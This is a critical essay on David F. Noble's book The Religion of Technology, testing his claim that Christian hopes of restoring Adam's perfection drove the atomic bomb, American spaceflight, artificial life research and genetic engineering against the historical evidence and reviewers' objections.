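# David F. Noble on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial life and genetic engineering in The Religion of Technology

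## The book and its argument

*The Religion of Technology: The Divinity of Man and the Spirit of Invention* is a 1997 book by the historian David F. Noble (1945–2010). Noble argues that Western technology grew out of a Christian hope that human beings could use their inventions to regain the perfection Adam lost. He calls this belief the religion of technology, and he thinks it still moves scientists and engineers, including many who profess no faith. The first half of the book follows the belief from the ninth century to nineteenth-century America. The second half deals with nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. Noble calls these the "technologies of transcendence", where transcendence means escape from the limits of mortal, bodily, earthly life.

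Noble taught at York University in Toronto from 1991 until his death, and he made his name with two Marxist histories of American industry. *America by Design* (1977) is about engineers and the rise of the corporation. In *Forces of Production* (1984), which is about factory automation, Noble argues that the US military steered automation toward costly numerically controlled machine tools without a clear economic case for them. Misa (2011), in the memorial essay *David F. Noble*, groups *The Religion of Technology* with two other late books and remarks that all three lack a sustained Marxist perspective. The main actors in *The Religion of Technology* are monks, prophets and devout engineers, rather than the Air Force and the corporations of the earlier histories.

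### A literal claim

Noble starts from the observation that enthusiasm for technology and fundamentalist religion were both growing in the 1990s, often among the same Americans. *The Religion of Technology*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing that reproduces much of his introduction, shows that he rejects two common explanations. The first is that reason and technology drive religion out, which makes a religious revival an anomaly. The second is that technical reason leaves people spiritually empty, so they turn to religion to fill the gap. Noble objects that both explanations treat technology and religion as opposites, when in his account the two "are merged, and always have been".

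Noble means his thesis "literally and historically". He argues that particular Christian doctrines about Adam, salvation and the end of time gave people reasons to value invention, and that those reasons have remained part of the technological enterprise ever since. Many writers have compared technology to a religion because it arouses awe and devotion, or because it seems to have its own priesthood, rituals and creed. The book's title suggests the same comparison, but Noble says he is not making it. His claim is stronger and, in principle, easier to check, because it concerns what identifiable people believed.

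Noble then makes it harder to check. In a passage that appears in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*, he extends the thesis to people in whom "the religious compulsion is largely unconscious, obscured by a secularized vocabulary". A Methodist engineer now counts in favour of the thesis, and so does an atheist engineer who talks about perfection. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books, writing in December 1998, counted at least five things that Noble seems to mean by the religion of technology:

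- the idea that technical progress will overcome the effects of Adam's sin
- the belief that it will make the world ready for Christ's return
- the habit, among some evangelical technologists, of assuming that their work must be God's work
- the secular view that inventions are worth having because they make life easier
- the attempt to exercise powers that earlier ages reserved to God

Only the first two are the medieval doctrine whose history Noble traces. The fourth is not religious, so anyone who includes it in the thesis will find believers everywhere.

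### From Adam to Francis Bacon

The doctrine begins with the book of Genesis, in which God makes Adam in his own image and gives him rule over the earth. In the tradition Noble describes, this divine likeness included immortality and a complete knowledge of nature. Adam and Eve then disobeyed God, and humanity lost its original perfection in what Christians call the Fall. Augustine, the most influential of the early Church fathers, thought tools and crafts belonged to the fallen world and offered no way out of it. In Noble's account, as Gerrie reports in *Techno-Eschatology* (2005), Augustine saw technology as a crutch with which sinful humanity tried in vain to overcome its own nature.

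Noble traces the break with Augustine to John Scotus Erigena, a philosopher at the ninth-century court of Charles the Bald, Charlemagne's grandson. Erigena reworked *The Marriage of Philology and Mercury*, a fifth-century allegory of the arts by Martianus Capella, and gave a place in it to the mechanical arts, meaning crafts and practical skills, which learned men had looked down on. As Noble reconstructs it, Erigena reasoned roughly that Adam knew the arts from the beginning and that the Fall obscured this knowledge without destroying it. People who study and practise the arts therefore recover some of what Adam knew, and to that extent the divine likeness too. Stalder's review, *The Religion of Technology*, quotes Noble's summary of Erigena's position, that the arts are "man's links with the Divine, their cultivation a means of salvation". Christians who wanted to rise above earthly life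 had until then mainly withdrawn from the world, but Erigena's argument allowed them to pursue that goal through practical work as well.

According to Noble, the timetable that Erigena's idea lacked came from Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria whose prophecies led people to expect a new age before the end of the world. In the thirteenth century the Franciscan scholar Roger Bacon combined the two men's ideas. On Noble's reading, Bacon thought that progress in the arts would restore humanity's lost likeness to God and prepare for the coming kingdom, and that it was also a sign that the kingdom was near. Bacon also worried that Christians would need the useful arts to withstand the Antichrist.

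The New York Review of Books reviewer complains that Noble never distinguishes millenarianism from apocalypticism. Millenarianism is the belief that the saints will reign on earth for a thousand years, a reign that human effort may help to prepare. Apocalypticism is the belief that the end of the world and the Last Judgment are close. A monk who expects the Last Judgment within his lifetime has no religious reason to build a better watermill, since God will end the world with or without it, but he would have one if he expected a long earthly kingdom first. The reviewer points out that millenarianism, the only one of the two beliefs that gives invention a purpose, was also much rarer. The same confusion appears in Kirkus Reviews' *The Religion of Technology*, which lists the conviction that apocalypse is imminent as one of two early impulses behind technical progress, without saying why anyone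 who held it would want to invent anything. The objection matters most for Noble's treatment of the atomic bomb, where the religious language is nearly all about the end of the world.

The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626) is the last figure the modern chapters depend on. Bacon held that Adam lost both his innocence and his dominion over nature at the Fall. Faith would restore the innocence, and science, by which Bacon meant science with practical results, would restore the dominion and in the meantime bring "the relief of man's estate". The followers who gathered around Samuel Hartlib, a German émigré in London, saw each advance in the control of nature as a step toward the millennium. Bacon also wrote a utopia, *New Atlantis*, whose scientists cure diseases thought incurable and make new species. Noble returns to that passage when he discusses genetic engineering.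 Between Bacon and the twentieth century, he traces the same hope through the Freemasons, the French positivist Auguste Comte and American utopian novelists such as Edward Bellamy, whose work still promises perfection but with less explicit theology.

Commentators disagree about how much of this is Noble's own discovery. Misa describes the late books as resting mostly on Noble's reading of primary texts, while the New York Review of Books reviewer says the citations are often secondhand and names scholars Noble relied on, above all Charles Webster for the material on Bacon and his followers. The second description seems more accurate for the early chapters. The medieval story has well-known precursors, which The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012) lays out. The historian Lynn White argued in the 1960s and 1970s that Latin Christianity had favoured technical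 progress, and he drew on Ernst Benz, who thought the image of God as a craftsman had helped.

George Ovitt tested both men's claims in *The Restoration of Perfection* (1987) and reached a more modest conclusion. He found that medieval writers thought well of the mechanical arts but ranked them lowest among the arts. Monks valued labour for its effect on the labourer's soul and cared much less about its products. When Benedictine houses could get lay brothers or hired men to do the work, the monks stopped doing it. The blog sums up the medieval attitude as positive but hardly enthusiastic, which falls short of a religion of technology.

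It is also unclear whether the beliefs or the inventions came first. The religious scholar Michael Barnes, in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, notes that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new techniques of glass-making all preceded Joachim's prophecies. This weakens Noble's argument less than Barnes supposes, because Noble's story starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. But Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a sympathetic retelling of the book, says it is uncertain why the theology of the useful arts changed at all, and suggests that the horse collar and the iron plough may have changed it by transforming daily life in northern Europe. If so, the inventions produced the belief at the very start of the tradition. Noble's early chapters establish that a line of learned Christians thought the arts could help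 undo the Fall, but they give much less evidence that this belief led people to build mills.

### The plan of the second half

Noble's *The Religion of Technology* has seven historical chapters in Part I, "Technology and Transcendence", and four modern ones in Part II, "Technologies of Transcendence". Chapter 8, "Armageddon: Atomic Weapons", is the shortest of the four and connects the bomb with Christian expectations of the world's end. Chapter 9, "The Ascent of the Saints: Space Exploration", treats rocketry as an attempt to enter heaven bodily and draws on the religious lives of engineers and astronauts in the American programme. Chapter 10, "The Immortal Mind: Artificial Intelligence", begins with Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body and better off without it, and ends with researchers who hope to move human minds into machines. Chapter 11, "Powers of Perfection: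 Genetic Engineering", covers the Human Genome Project and the prospect of correcting or redesigning human beings. The book ends with a conclusion on "The Politics of Perfection" and an appendix on gender, in which Noble argues that the tradition left women out because it saw Adam as its model of perfection and Eve as the cause of his ruin.

The book has no chapter on artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike, self-reproducing or evolving systems in software or machines. Reviewers generally discuss it together with artificial intelligence. Stalder treats the two as a single dream of making something superior to man, and The New York Review of Books reviewer describes artificial life as an idea that came out of artificial intelligence research. *Of God and the Machine*, the Los Angeles Times review, instead lists artificial life as one of the book's three modern subjects, and then seems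 to apply the name to geneticists as well.

The title of chapter 6, "The New Adam", is similarly misleading. The chapter is in the historical half of the book, between "Heavenly Virtuosi" and the American chapter, "The New Eden", although it sounds like a chapter on engineered humans. Its subject is probably the Freemasons, since reviewers who go through the book in order reach them at about this point, and Trotter (1998), in *The Religion of Technology*, calls them "a brotherhood of sons of Adam". The idea of a restored or newly made Adam returns in Part II. In Noble's *The Ascent of the Saints* (1997), an excerpt from the spaceflight chapter, the astronaut is "another Adam".

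### Three claims in one

For each modern technology he discusses, Noble argues that the people who built it were religious, that their religion shaped what they built, and that the result is bad for people. These three claims need different evidence, but he moves between them without much warning.

Sermons, letters and interviews can settle the claim about belief for a given engineer, but not for a profession, which would require knowing roughly what proportion of its members held the belief. They are even weaker evidence about the public, yet Noble writes in the introduction that "we demand deliverance" from our machines, where "we" means all of modern society. Gerrie observes that the book consists almost entirely of intellectuals' opinions, and that Noble never explains how their views became everyone else's unconscious faith.

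Influence is harder to show, because it requires a decision that would have gone differently if the people making it had believed something else. Noble sometimes looks for one, as when he asks why the United States sent men into space if unmanned craft could have done the work more cheaply. More often he shows that a builder was devout and leaves the reader to infer the influence. The same quotations also fit Barnes's rival explanation, that people wanted the technology for ordinary reasons and justified it in Christian terms because their culture was Christian. On that account, Noble could be right about what every one of his engineers believed and still be wrong about what led to spaceflight.

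Noble concludes that "the technological pursuit of salvation has become a threat to our survival", because people focused on transcendence pay little attention to ordinary human needs. But religious motives need not produce harmful technology. The Los Angeles Times reviewer accepts the medieval half of the argument and credits the union of Christianity and technology with helping Europe overtake China, and with a thousand years of progress that most people would call beneficial. Harmful technology can also have secular motives, as Noble himself had shown with generals and managers in *Forces of Production*. If budgets and rivalries also decided what was built in Part II, freeing technology from religion would leave most of the danger in place.

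## Nuclear weapons and spaceflight: Noble's case for Armageddon and ascent

Noble begins the modern half of his book with the atomic bomb. In his account, scientists of the early twentieth century talked about progress in mostly secular terms, but the older religious hopes survived, and the catastrophes of the 1940s brought them back into the open. Keith Thomas, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes Noble as writing that the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, released forces "heretofore reserved to the Almighty".

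### Trinity and after

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, code-named the test Trinity. Noble traces the name to a poem by John Donne, whom he calls "a contemporary of Francis Bacon". He argues that the poem's "Adamic emphasis" points to the restoration of Adam's perfection and divine likeness.

In the early 1960s Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, asked Oppenheimer about the name Trinity. Oppenheimer replied that he had been thinking of a poem Donne wrote just before his death. The Living Church's *Trinity, Technocracy, and Grace* identifies it as "A Hymn to God, my God, in My Sickness", in which Donne finds "both Adams met in me", meaning Adam and Christ. Oppenheimer conceded that this "still does not make a Trinity" and also cited a Donne sonnet that opens by addressing a "three-person'd God". He wrote that beyond this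 he had "no clues whatever".

So Noble is right that a religious poem inspired the name, but neither poem contains the doctrine he finds there. In the hymn Donne asks for Christ's blood to save him, and in the sonnet he begs God to remake him because he cannot do it himself, so human skill has no part in either rescue. Oppenheimer also described a quite different motive for building the bomb at his security clearance hearing. He said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

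Thomas replies that, by Noble's method, the space programme would prove that the ancient gods still matter to modern people, because NASA named its first crewed programme Mercury, its Moon rocket Saturn and its lunar missions Apollo. Noble could answer that Oppenheimer himself confirmed the link with Donne, while nobody at NASA worshipped Apollo. But people often take names from things they have read without believing in them, and Oppenheimer read widely. In a letter responding to the review, Seitz (1999) offers a Hindu explanation instead, which fits the facts about as well as Noble's. He notes that Oppenheimer associated the explosion with the Bhagavad Gita, that Hinduism has its own trinity of Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva, and that the earliest bombs looked rather like a lingam, a Hindu sacred emblem.

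Noble also cites the religious revival that followed the war. He argues that after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, predictions of global annihilation stimulated a new wave of evangelical expectation. Trotter lists some of his examples: the revivals of the evangelist Billy Graham, the preacher Jerry Falwell's sermons on nuclear war as the deliverance of Armageddon (the final battle in the Book of Revelation), and Winston Churchill's description of the bomb as "the Second Coming in Wrath". These are all reactions to a weapon that already existed, so they are good evidence that the bomb affected American religion, but Noble needs to show that religion influenced the bomb's development. Most of this language is also apocalyptic rather than millenarian, so it gives nobody a religious reason to want a better bomb. Thomas adds that Noble counts any fear of nuclear destruction as apocalyptic,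 however rational the fear may be.

Noble suggests that the weapons scientists took for granted that a Soviet "Antichrist" had diabolical designs, and that they saw their work as a holy cause. He compares the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, to a monastery, and says its elite technologists both expected annihilation and hoped to escape the earth in nuclear-powered spacecraft.

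The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore only partly supports Noble's case. According to the publisher's description of his book *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson found that many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral. He also found a number of liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and the Reagan-Bush agenda, and who are unlikely to have seen their work as a crusade against a Soviet Antichrist. And a Christian can think weapons work is morally justified, for example because it deters war, without thinking that it helps to redeem humanity.

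Stalder calls the nuclear chapter the weakest of the four modern ones. He suggests that the government planned the bomb centrally under the pressure of the Second World War, which left little room for other motives. This seems right about the wartime project but applies less well to Livermore, where scientists worked in peacetime and could choose other careers. Noble might have found better evidence there if he had asked the scientists about their beliefs as thoroughly as he later asked NASA's engineers.

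### Project Adam

The Redstone missile links the two chapters, since it could carry a nuclear warhead and later carried the first American into space. Wernher von Braun, who had designed long-range missiles for Nazi Germany, developed it at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama. In 1958 the agency proposed launching a man on a Redstone, a plan the army called Project Adam. According to Popular Science's *Riding Rocket to the Battlefield*, a single passenger in an ejectable compartment would rise to about 150 miles and come down without going into orbit.

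The army lost the project when the government created NASA that summer, but NASA borrowed the Redstone for its own Project Mercury. *The Ascent of the Saints* stresses that little changed. Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961 was nearly identical to the one the army had proposed, and people at Huntsville kept calling it Project Adam. Noble thinks the name is evidence that religion inspired crewed flight, with the astronaut as a new Adam "conceived to extend the promise of redemption across the celestial sea".

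Popular Science gives a plainer explanation, that the army wanted to evoke the idea of the first man. The two explanations are compatible, since von Braun chose the name and did write about spaceflight in religious terms. But if names are evidence of motives, so is NASA's later decision to replace the biblical name with that of a Roman god.

The army's arguments for Project Adam were secular. General John B. Medaris, von Braun's commanding officer, justified it as a way to transport troops. Spaceflight Histories reports that the army also persuaded the CIA to see it as a "national political psychological demonstration" that would help the United States in the Cold War. An expert panel at the Pentagon's research agency recommended rejecting it. *Other Means to the Same End*, part of NASA's official history of Mercury, records that Hugh Dryden, then head of NASA's predecessor, told Congress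 the flight would have "about the same technical value" as firing a young lady from a circus cannon. Although Dryden was a licensed Methodist lay preacher and is one of Noble's main examples of a devout leader at NASA, he judged Adam as an engineer. He did not oppose crewed flight in general, and Noble credits him with a central part in promoting it.

### Von Braun's new beginning

Von Braun nevertheless provides Noble's strongest evidence. Soon after he arrived in Huntsville, he predicted that once people could look down on the earth from an orbiting station, "fratricidal war will be banished" and humanity would enter the second phase of its history, "the cosmic age". In 1959 he wrote that it might be man's destiny to make the human race, and even life itself, immortal by travelling to other worlds. He also wrote that God's purpose was to send his Son to those worlds "to bring the gospel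 to them".

This is much closer to the medieval doctrine than anything in the nuclear chapter. Von Braun expects human effort, by means of a particular technology, to bring about a better age, which is a millenarian hope. (Noble calls von Braun's purpose "apocalyptic" and then, a paragraph later, describes his outlook as millenarian, so Thomas's complaint about the two terms applies here as well.)

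Noble thinks it "quite likely" that von Braun's "belated beliefs became genuine", though he admits that the religious pronouncements "sometimes seem a bit prepackaged". Von Braun had been a Nazi Party member and an SS officer, and Noble allows that one could call him an opportunist who built weapons for whoever would let him pursue spaceflight. There is decent evidence that his faith became sincere. He joined an Episcopal church in Huntsville and enrolled his daughters in Bible study, and his closest friends and neighbours vouched for his sincerity. Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked with him in both Germany and Alabama, recalled that some colleagues were surprised by how far his faith went.

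The recollection of Stuhlinger, a close colleague of von Braun, raises a different problem for Noble. Stuhlinger says that von Braun built all his space work on the exact laws of natural science, but that in religion "it was different" and von Braun preferred to ask no questions. Stuhlinger therefore saw the engineering and the faith as separate, although von Braun told audiences that they belonged together.

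The order of events is a bigger problem. Von Braun told a newspaper in 1968 that the significance of religious thinking had "dawned on me rather late", and he wrote elsewhere that his experience with science had led him to God. By his own account, then, he became seriously interested in religion after he began building rockets, so that interest can't explain why he began. Noble writes as if von Braun had been in "determined pursuit of extraterrestrial transcendence" all along, even while he worked for the Third Reich. If Noble means only that von Braun badly wanted to go to space, the claim is uncontroversial. If he means that von Braun had an unconscious religious drive, there is no way to check it.

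### Believers at NASA

Like von Braun, Medaris was a believer. He oversaw the development of the Redstone and the first American satellite, and said nobody could have had his success in space "without God's help". He found his faith in wartime England, and repeated bouts of cancer strengthened it. He left the army in 1960 and eventually became a priest. James Fletcher, a Mormon physicist who headed NASA twice, described the exploration of space as a "God-given desire".

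Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator from 1958 to 1965, left sermons in which Noble hears "the transcendent strains of the religion of technology". In one, Dryden said that sin had damaged the image of God in human beings and that patient effort could restore it, as a restorer brings back an old painting. This sounds like Erigena, but Dryden was asking his congregation to become better people, with Jesus as the model, by bringing out "those elements in our character which are God-like". He also believed that God had shared some of his creative power with humanity, and he hoped that human hands and brains might become channels for God's kingdom. But in the passages Noble quotes, he never claims that machines will restore what Adam lost.

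Noble relies mainly on testimony to show that the space workforce was religious. William Lucas, a Baptist lay reader who became director of NASA's Huntsville centre in 1974, told him that in the space community "the oddity was not the believer but the nonbeliever". Rodney Johnson, who planned lunar missions, thought the space programme had proportionately more people of deep faith than any other field. Jerry Klumas, a systems engineer in Houston, said NASA's Christians were "not a minority" and that administrators gave Bible-study groups meeting rooms. The Los Angeles Times reviewer picks out a blunter remark by Brigadier General Robert Campbell, that there was "no room for agnostics" in the space and missile programme.

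These men were in a position to know their colleagues, but as active churchmen they would also have met many other believers. Klumas had helped to found a church for NASA people near the Houston centre. Noble also notes that northern Alabama was generally religious, so other employers in Huntsville presumably had many Christian workers too. Thomas guesses that NASA's born-again Christians were "an unrepresentative minority". He and Lucas could both be right, because Lucas meant Christians of every kind. Neither gives a count. The historian Kendrick Oliver later treated the subject more fully.

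Some of these engineers' beliefs are also awkward for Noble. Tom Henderson, who designed mission simulators and trained astronauts, told him that Adam was "brilliant", that the civilisation Adam started perished in the Flood, and that humanity has had to climb "the hill of knowledge" again. No other NASA employee in the chapter comes so close to the medieval idea of recovering Adam's knowledge. But Henderson had no religious need for NASA, because he expected Christ to complete the restoration, after which, he said, "I will be able to travel in space without a spaceship". Klumas, similarly, took the growth of knowledge through space exploration as a sign that the end-times were near. That belief gives the rockets some religious meaning, but it is hardly a reason to build them.

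### Genesis, Communion and the chapel

On Christmas Eve 1968 the crew of Apollo 8, the first people to orbit the Moon, read the first ten verses of Genesis in a live broadcast. They had the text in their flight manual. National Catholic Reporter (2026) traces the choice to Christine Laitin, who suggested the passage to her husband, a government official helping with the mission. It also notes that William Anders, one of the three readers, was a Catholic at the time. Trotter reports that Noble claims the first astronauts were all devout Protestants, which cannot be true if he includes this crew.

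Madalyn Murray O'Hair, the atheist whose earlier lawsuit had helped end compulsory prayer in public schools, protested within days. In August 1969 she sued NASA to stop it permitting religious activities. NASA's legal position was that the astronauts were exercising their own rights and that the agency would neither direct nor restrict them. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, went further and called the reading "a proper and fitting thing to do". According to Noble, Paine's administration also quietly encouraged a show of public support, and over a million petitions arrived from a religious radio network. A federal court dismissed the suit that December, and in March 1971 the Supreme Court declined to hear O'Hair's final appeal.

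Buzz Aldrin, a Presbyterian Sunday-school teacher, took Communion on the Moon during Apollo 11 in July 1969. In Stalder's retelling, Aldrin asked Mission Control for radio silence, unpacked a small kit from his pastor, and read from the Bible. Thomas writes in his review that this was Aldrin's first act on the lunar surface, but Seitz points out that he did it inside the lander, with his helmet off. Aldrin waited more than a year to comment on it publicly.

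President Nixon called the week of the Moon landing the greatest "since the beginning of the world, the Creation". Noble treats the remark as evidence that the religion of technology had spread beyond the engineers. But Billy Graham, Nixon's religious adviser and America's best-known evangelist, corrected Nixon, naming Christ's birth, crucifixion and resurrection as greater events. Graham was happy to support the astronauts, but he did not rank the landing with the events that Christians believe save them.

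In the early 1970s Medaris led a campaign for a Chapel of the Astronauts on public land beside the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Paine, Fletcher, Graham and many members of Congress backed it, but it needed congressional action, and its supporters gave up. Noble says this was "no doubt" because O'Hair's lawsuits had made Congress cautious. Thomas thinks the failure hints that there were fewer believers than Noble supposes. Noble's explanation seems better, given who supported the chapel, although his "no doubt" suggests that he inferred it. Officials stayed outspoken in private. In 1972 NASA's director of public affairs wrote to a member of the public that the Apollo missions "could not have succeeded without the help of God".

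Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in April 2026, also included religious acts. It remains NASA's latest crewed lunar mission, since NASA (2026) plans to keep Artemis III in low Earth orbit. Religion News Service's *Astronaut Victor Glover is still trying to find the spiritual words* (2026) reports that Glover, the pilot, took Communion with his crewmate Jeremy Hansen before the launch. Just before the spacecraft passed behind the Moon, Glover spoke of Christ's command to love God and one's neighbour.

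### Why send people?

Noble looks for religion's influence on the programme itself in the decision to send people at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States wanted scientific knowledge and surveillance from space.
2. Unmanned craft such as Explorer, the first American satellite, could provide both more cheaply, because much of the work and cost of a crewed flight goes into keeping the astronauts alive.
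3. Science and surveillance therefore do not explain why the United States sent astronauts.
4. The explanation is religious inspiration "coupled with Cold War competition", as the name Adam and von Braun's writings show.

The first three steps are plausible. But Cold War competition might explain the decision without religion. A government that wants to impress the world gains more by sending a person into space than by sending instruments, and once its rival has sent a person, another satellite will not seem like an adequate response. The army was already making this kind of argument when it described Project Adam to the CIA as a psychological demonstration. Noble includes the rivalry in his explanation but never considers how much it would have achieved alone.

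After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, each of the American armed services drew up its own plan for crewed flight, according to Popular Science. The idea therefore did not depend on the devout community at Huntsville. More importantly, the officially atheist Soviet Union put the first man in space, Yuri Gagarin, a month before Shepard flew. Thomas argues that Christian millenarianism hardly accounts for Soviet achievements in space, and Trotter notes that Noble mentions the Soviet programme only in passing.

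Noble could reply that Soviet engineers were following another branch of the same faith, since elsewhere in the book he calls Marxism the most influential Western prophetic system since Joachim of Fiore. But if Methodist lay preachers and Soviet atheists both count as believers, the thesis can no longer explain why one country sends people into space and another does not.

*Otherworldy Dreams* (Vallianatos, 2012) quotes Noble's introduction as saying that religious preoccupations are "a major motivation" behind space travel. Noble's chapter supports this for some of the people who did the work, and faith quite possibly kept them going through long hours and failed launches. It does not show that the United States would have stayed out of space, or sent only machines, if they had all been agnostics. Noble's most specific example of a belief affecting NASA's choices is Fletcher. Noble says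 that Fletcher's Mormon belief in many inhabited worlds led him to promote the Viking mission to Mars and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, neither of which involved a crew.

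## Artificial life, genetic engineering and posthuman beings: Noble's case for a new Adam

The astronaut whom Noble calls another Adam is an ordinary person in an unusual place. In the last two chapters, Noble turns to people who hope to make a new kind of being or remake the existing one. They work in artificial life, which starts with nonliving software or machinery, and in genetic engineering, which alters the DNA of living organisms.

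The Los Angeles Times reviewer uses one name for both fields, which obscures a difference in the beliefs Noble attributes to each group. According to Thomas, Noble claims that many genetic engineers are evangelical Christians, but admits that most researchers in artificial life and artificial intelligence "were professed agnostics or atheists".

### Gods of small universes

Biologists can study only life on earth, and they cannot rerun its history. Researchers in artificial life hoped to get around these limits by building systems that reproduce and evolve, and to give the theory of evolution a broader context and a firmer mathematical basis.

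In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could, in principle, reproduce. His machine follows a description of itself to build a second machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the description so that it can repeat the process. In the 1990s the evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray did something similar in software with a program called Tierra. Short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory, random errors altered some of the copies, and the variants that reproduced better spread. Some variants were parasites that used other programs' copying instructions.

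Noble reads this work as a human repetition of the Creation, in which Adam's descendants will make creatures of their own, as God made Adam, and perhaps be succeeded by them. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* repeats a remark that Noble quotes from one researcher: "I am God to the universes I create". The remark is weaker evidence for Noble's reading than it looks. A programmer sets the laws of a simulated world, can inspect everything in it and can switch it off, so the comparison nearly describes what the programmer does, and an atheist could make it.

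Noble has better support from the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, whom the same post quotes. Helmreich studied researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and found that "Judeo-Christian stories of the creation" influenced their discussions of why a computer might count as a world. So the stories did affect how these people understood their programs, but this doesn't show that anyone wrote a program in order to recover what Adam lost. At least one researcher in the field also remained interested in the earth, contrary to what Noble's argument about transcendence would suggest. Hayles reports that Ray proposed a plan to preserve biodiversity at the 1994 artificial life conference.

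Noble also cites Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ranked artificial intelligence as the third great event in cosmic history, after the world's creation and the first living things. The list puts a human invention on a level with the work of God. But it contains no Adam and no Fall, and a materialist could accept it by taking "creation" to mean the start of the universe. Fredkin's courses on "saving the world" are more useful to Noble. Fredkin hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace and harmony, which is a fairly clear case of a millenarian hope in secular form. (He also built a fortress in the Caribbean in case of nuclear war, so he was apparently not counting on it.)

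Noble's institutional example is a 1980 NASA team that studied self-reproducing machines. Thomas, following Noble, calls it the Self-Reproducing Systems Concept Team. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calls it the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, which is probably correct, since Robert Freitas was one of its four members.

The leaders of a NASA summer study in California had decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems because they considered the subject too controversial. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that someone address it, so four participants left another team to form a new one. One of them, Georg von Tiesenhausen, had worked on the German V-2 rocket and then at Huntsville, so Noble could connect von Braun's circle to the new project.

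Freitas and Merkle describe an economic motive. In 1979 a NASA working group asked how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment and about $1 billion. An ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, but one that could also build more factories would take less than 20, because the number of factories would grow exponentially. The 1980 team proposed to start with a robot that assembled a copy of itself from ready-made parts, such as circuit cards and arm joints. Later versions would use smaller parts and eventually build the machines that make the parts.

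*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) presented the team's results in a chapter on a self-replicating lunar factory. The chapter includes some discussion of cultural and psychological consequences. But Frosch had promoted the idea as a "productive machine economy", and after he left, NASA's new leadership declined to pay for it. Noble is right that the agency considered machines that reproduce, but it seems to have done so mainly to make lunar industry affordable.

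### From the homunculus to the genome

Noble traces genetic engineering to older ideas about creating life. The sixteenth-century alchemist Paracelsus speculated about making a homunculus, a miniature human being, and in Jewish legend Rabbi Low of Prague brought a clay figure, the golem, to life. Trotter reports that Noble compares the geneticists' dream with both stories and with God's creation of Adam. The golem also appears in the chapter on artificial intelligence. Stalder says Noble was amused to find that three pioneers of that field, von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, all believed they were descended from the rabbi.

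The golem is an odd precursor to a Christian doctrine, since a rabbi who animates clay is not recovering anything that Adam lost. The golem tradition is also less continuous than Noble's argument requires. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, describes the medieval Jewish discussions of golems as brief, obscure and few, and dates the full development of the familiar version to the twentieth century. A scientist who grew up with the tale may therefore have learned a largely modern story.

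Noble writes that medieval myths of making human life "no doubt fueled, consciously or not" the development of human genetic engineering. Thomas complains that Noble gives no specific evidence for this.

Noble then turns to actual proposals. In the 1930s the geneticist Hermann J. Muller issued a manifesto which, in Trotter's summary, declared that the breeding of genius should be a human birthright. Muller's eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity's inherited qualities, relied on choosing parents. By 1969 biologists knew the structure of DNA and could imagine changing the genes themselves. That year Robert Sinsheimer, another geneticist, called for a "new eugenics" that would bring the unfit up to the highest level.

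Both men wanted something that can fairly be called perfection. But Noble uses "birthright" to mean Adam's lost immortality and knowledge, and Muller did not mean that. Muller was a socialist who later became president of the American Humanist Association, a secular body, and in his manifesto he looked forward to better people than had existed before.

Sinsheimer later helped launch the Human Genome Project, a federally funded effort to map and sequence all human genes that began in 1990. People used religious language about it from early on. At a 1985 conference on the idea, a speaker announced that "we have discovered the language in which God created life". President Clinton used almost the same words when he presented the first draft of the genome in June 2000. Salvo's *Breed Between the Lines* notes that Francis Collins, the project's director, was on the platform with him.

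Francis Collins is Noble's best example in genetics. He belonged to the American Scientific Affiliation, an organisation of evangelical Christians, and called the Human Genome Project "the most important and the most significant" project that humankind had ever mounted. Noble adds that most churches endorsed the project and that geneticists and theologians held an official dialogue.

Collins's colleagues, however, did not treat his faith as normal. When Collins became director of the National Institutes of Health, according to Boyer (2010) in *The Covenant*, he read in The New York Times that many fellow scientists thought he suffered from "dementia", and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to his "profoundly anti-scientific beliefs". Collins seems to have been an oddity in genetics because he was a believer, whereas one of Noble's witnesses said that the nonbeliever was the oddity at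 NASA.

The Nation's *Germline Warfare* quotes Collins's worry that some people would argue for taking charge of human evolution to reach "some higher state". The best-known enthusiast for doing so was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and an atheist. At a 1998 conference at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Watson asked why scientists should not add genes if they could "make better human beings" by doing so. If a hope of restoring Adam were the main force behind human genetic engineering, as Noble's thesis implies, one would expect Collins to be the enthusiast and Watson to be the one with worries.

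### Co-creators and the grail

Noble connects laboratory work with theology through the idea that scientists are co-creators with God. The reasoning is roughly that God's creative work continues after the first week of Genesis, and that he made human beings in his image, which includes the ability to create. People who create something new therefore take part in God's work, although they remain creatures and depend on him. On this view, a geneticist who makes a new plant or treats an inherited disease may be doing what God intended.

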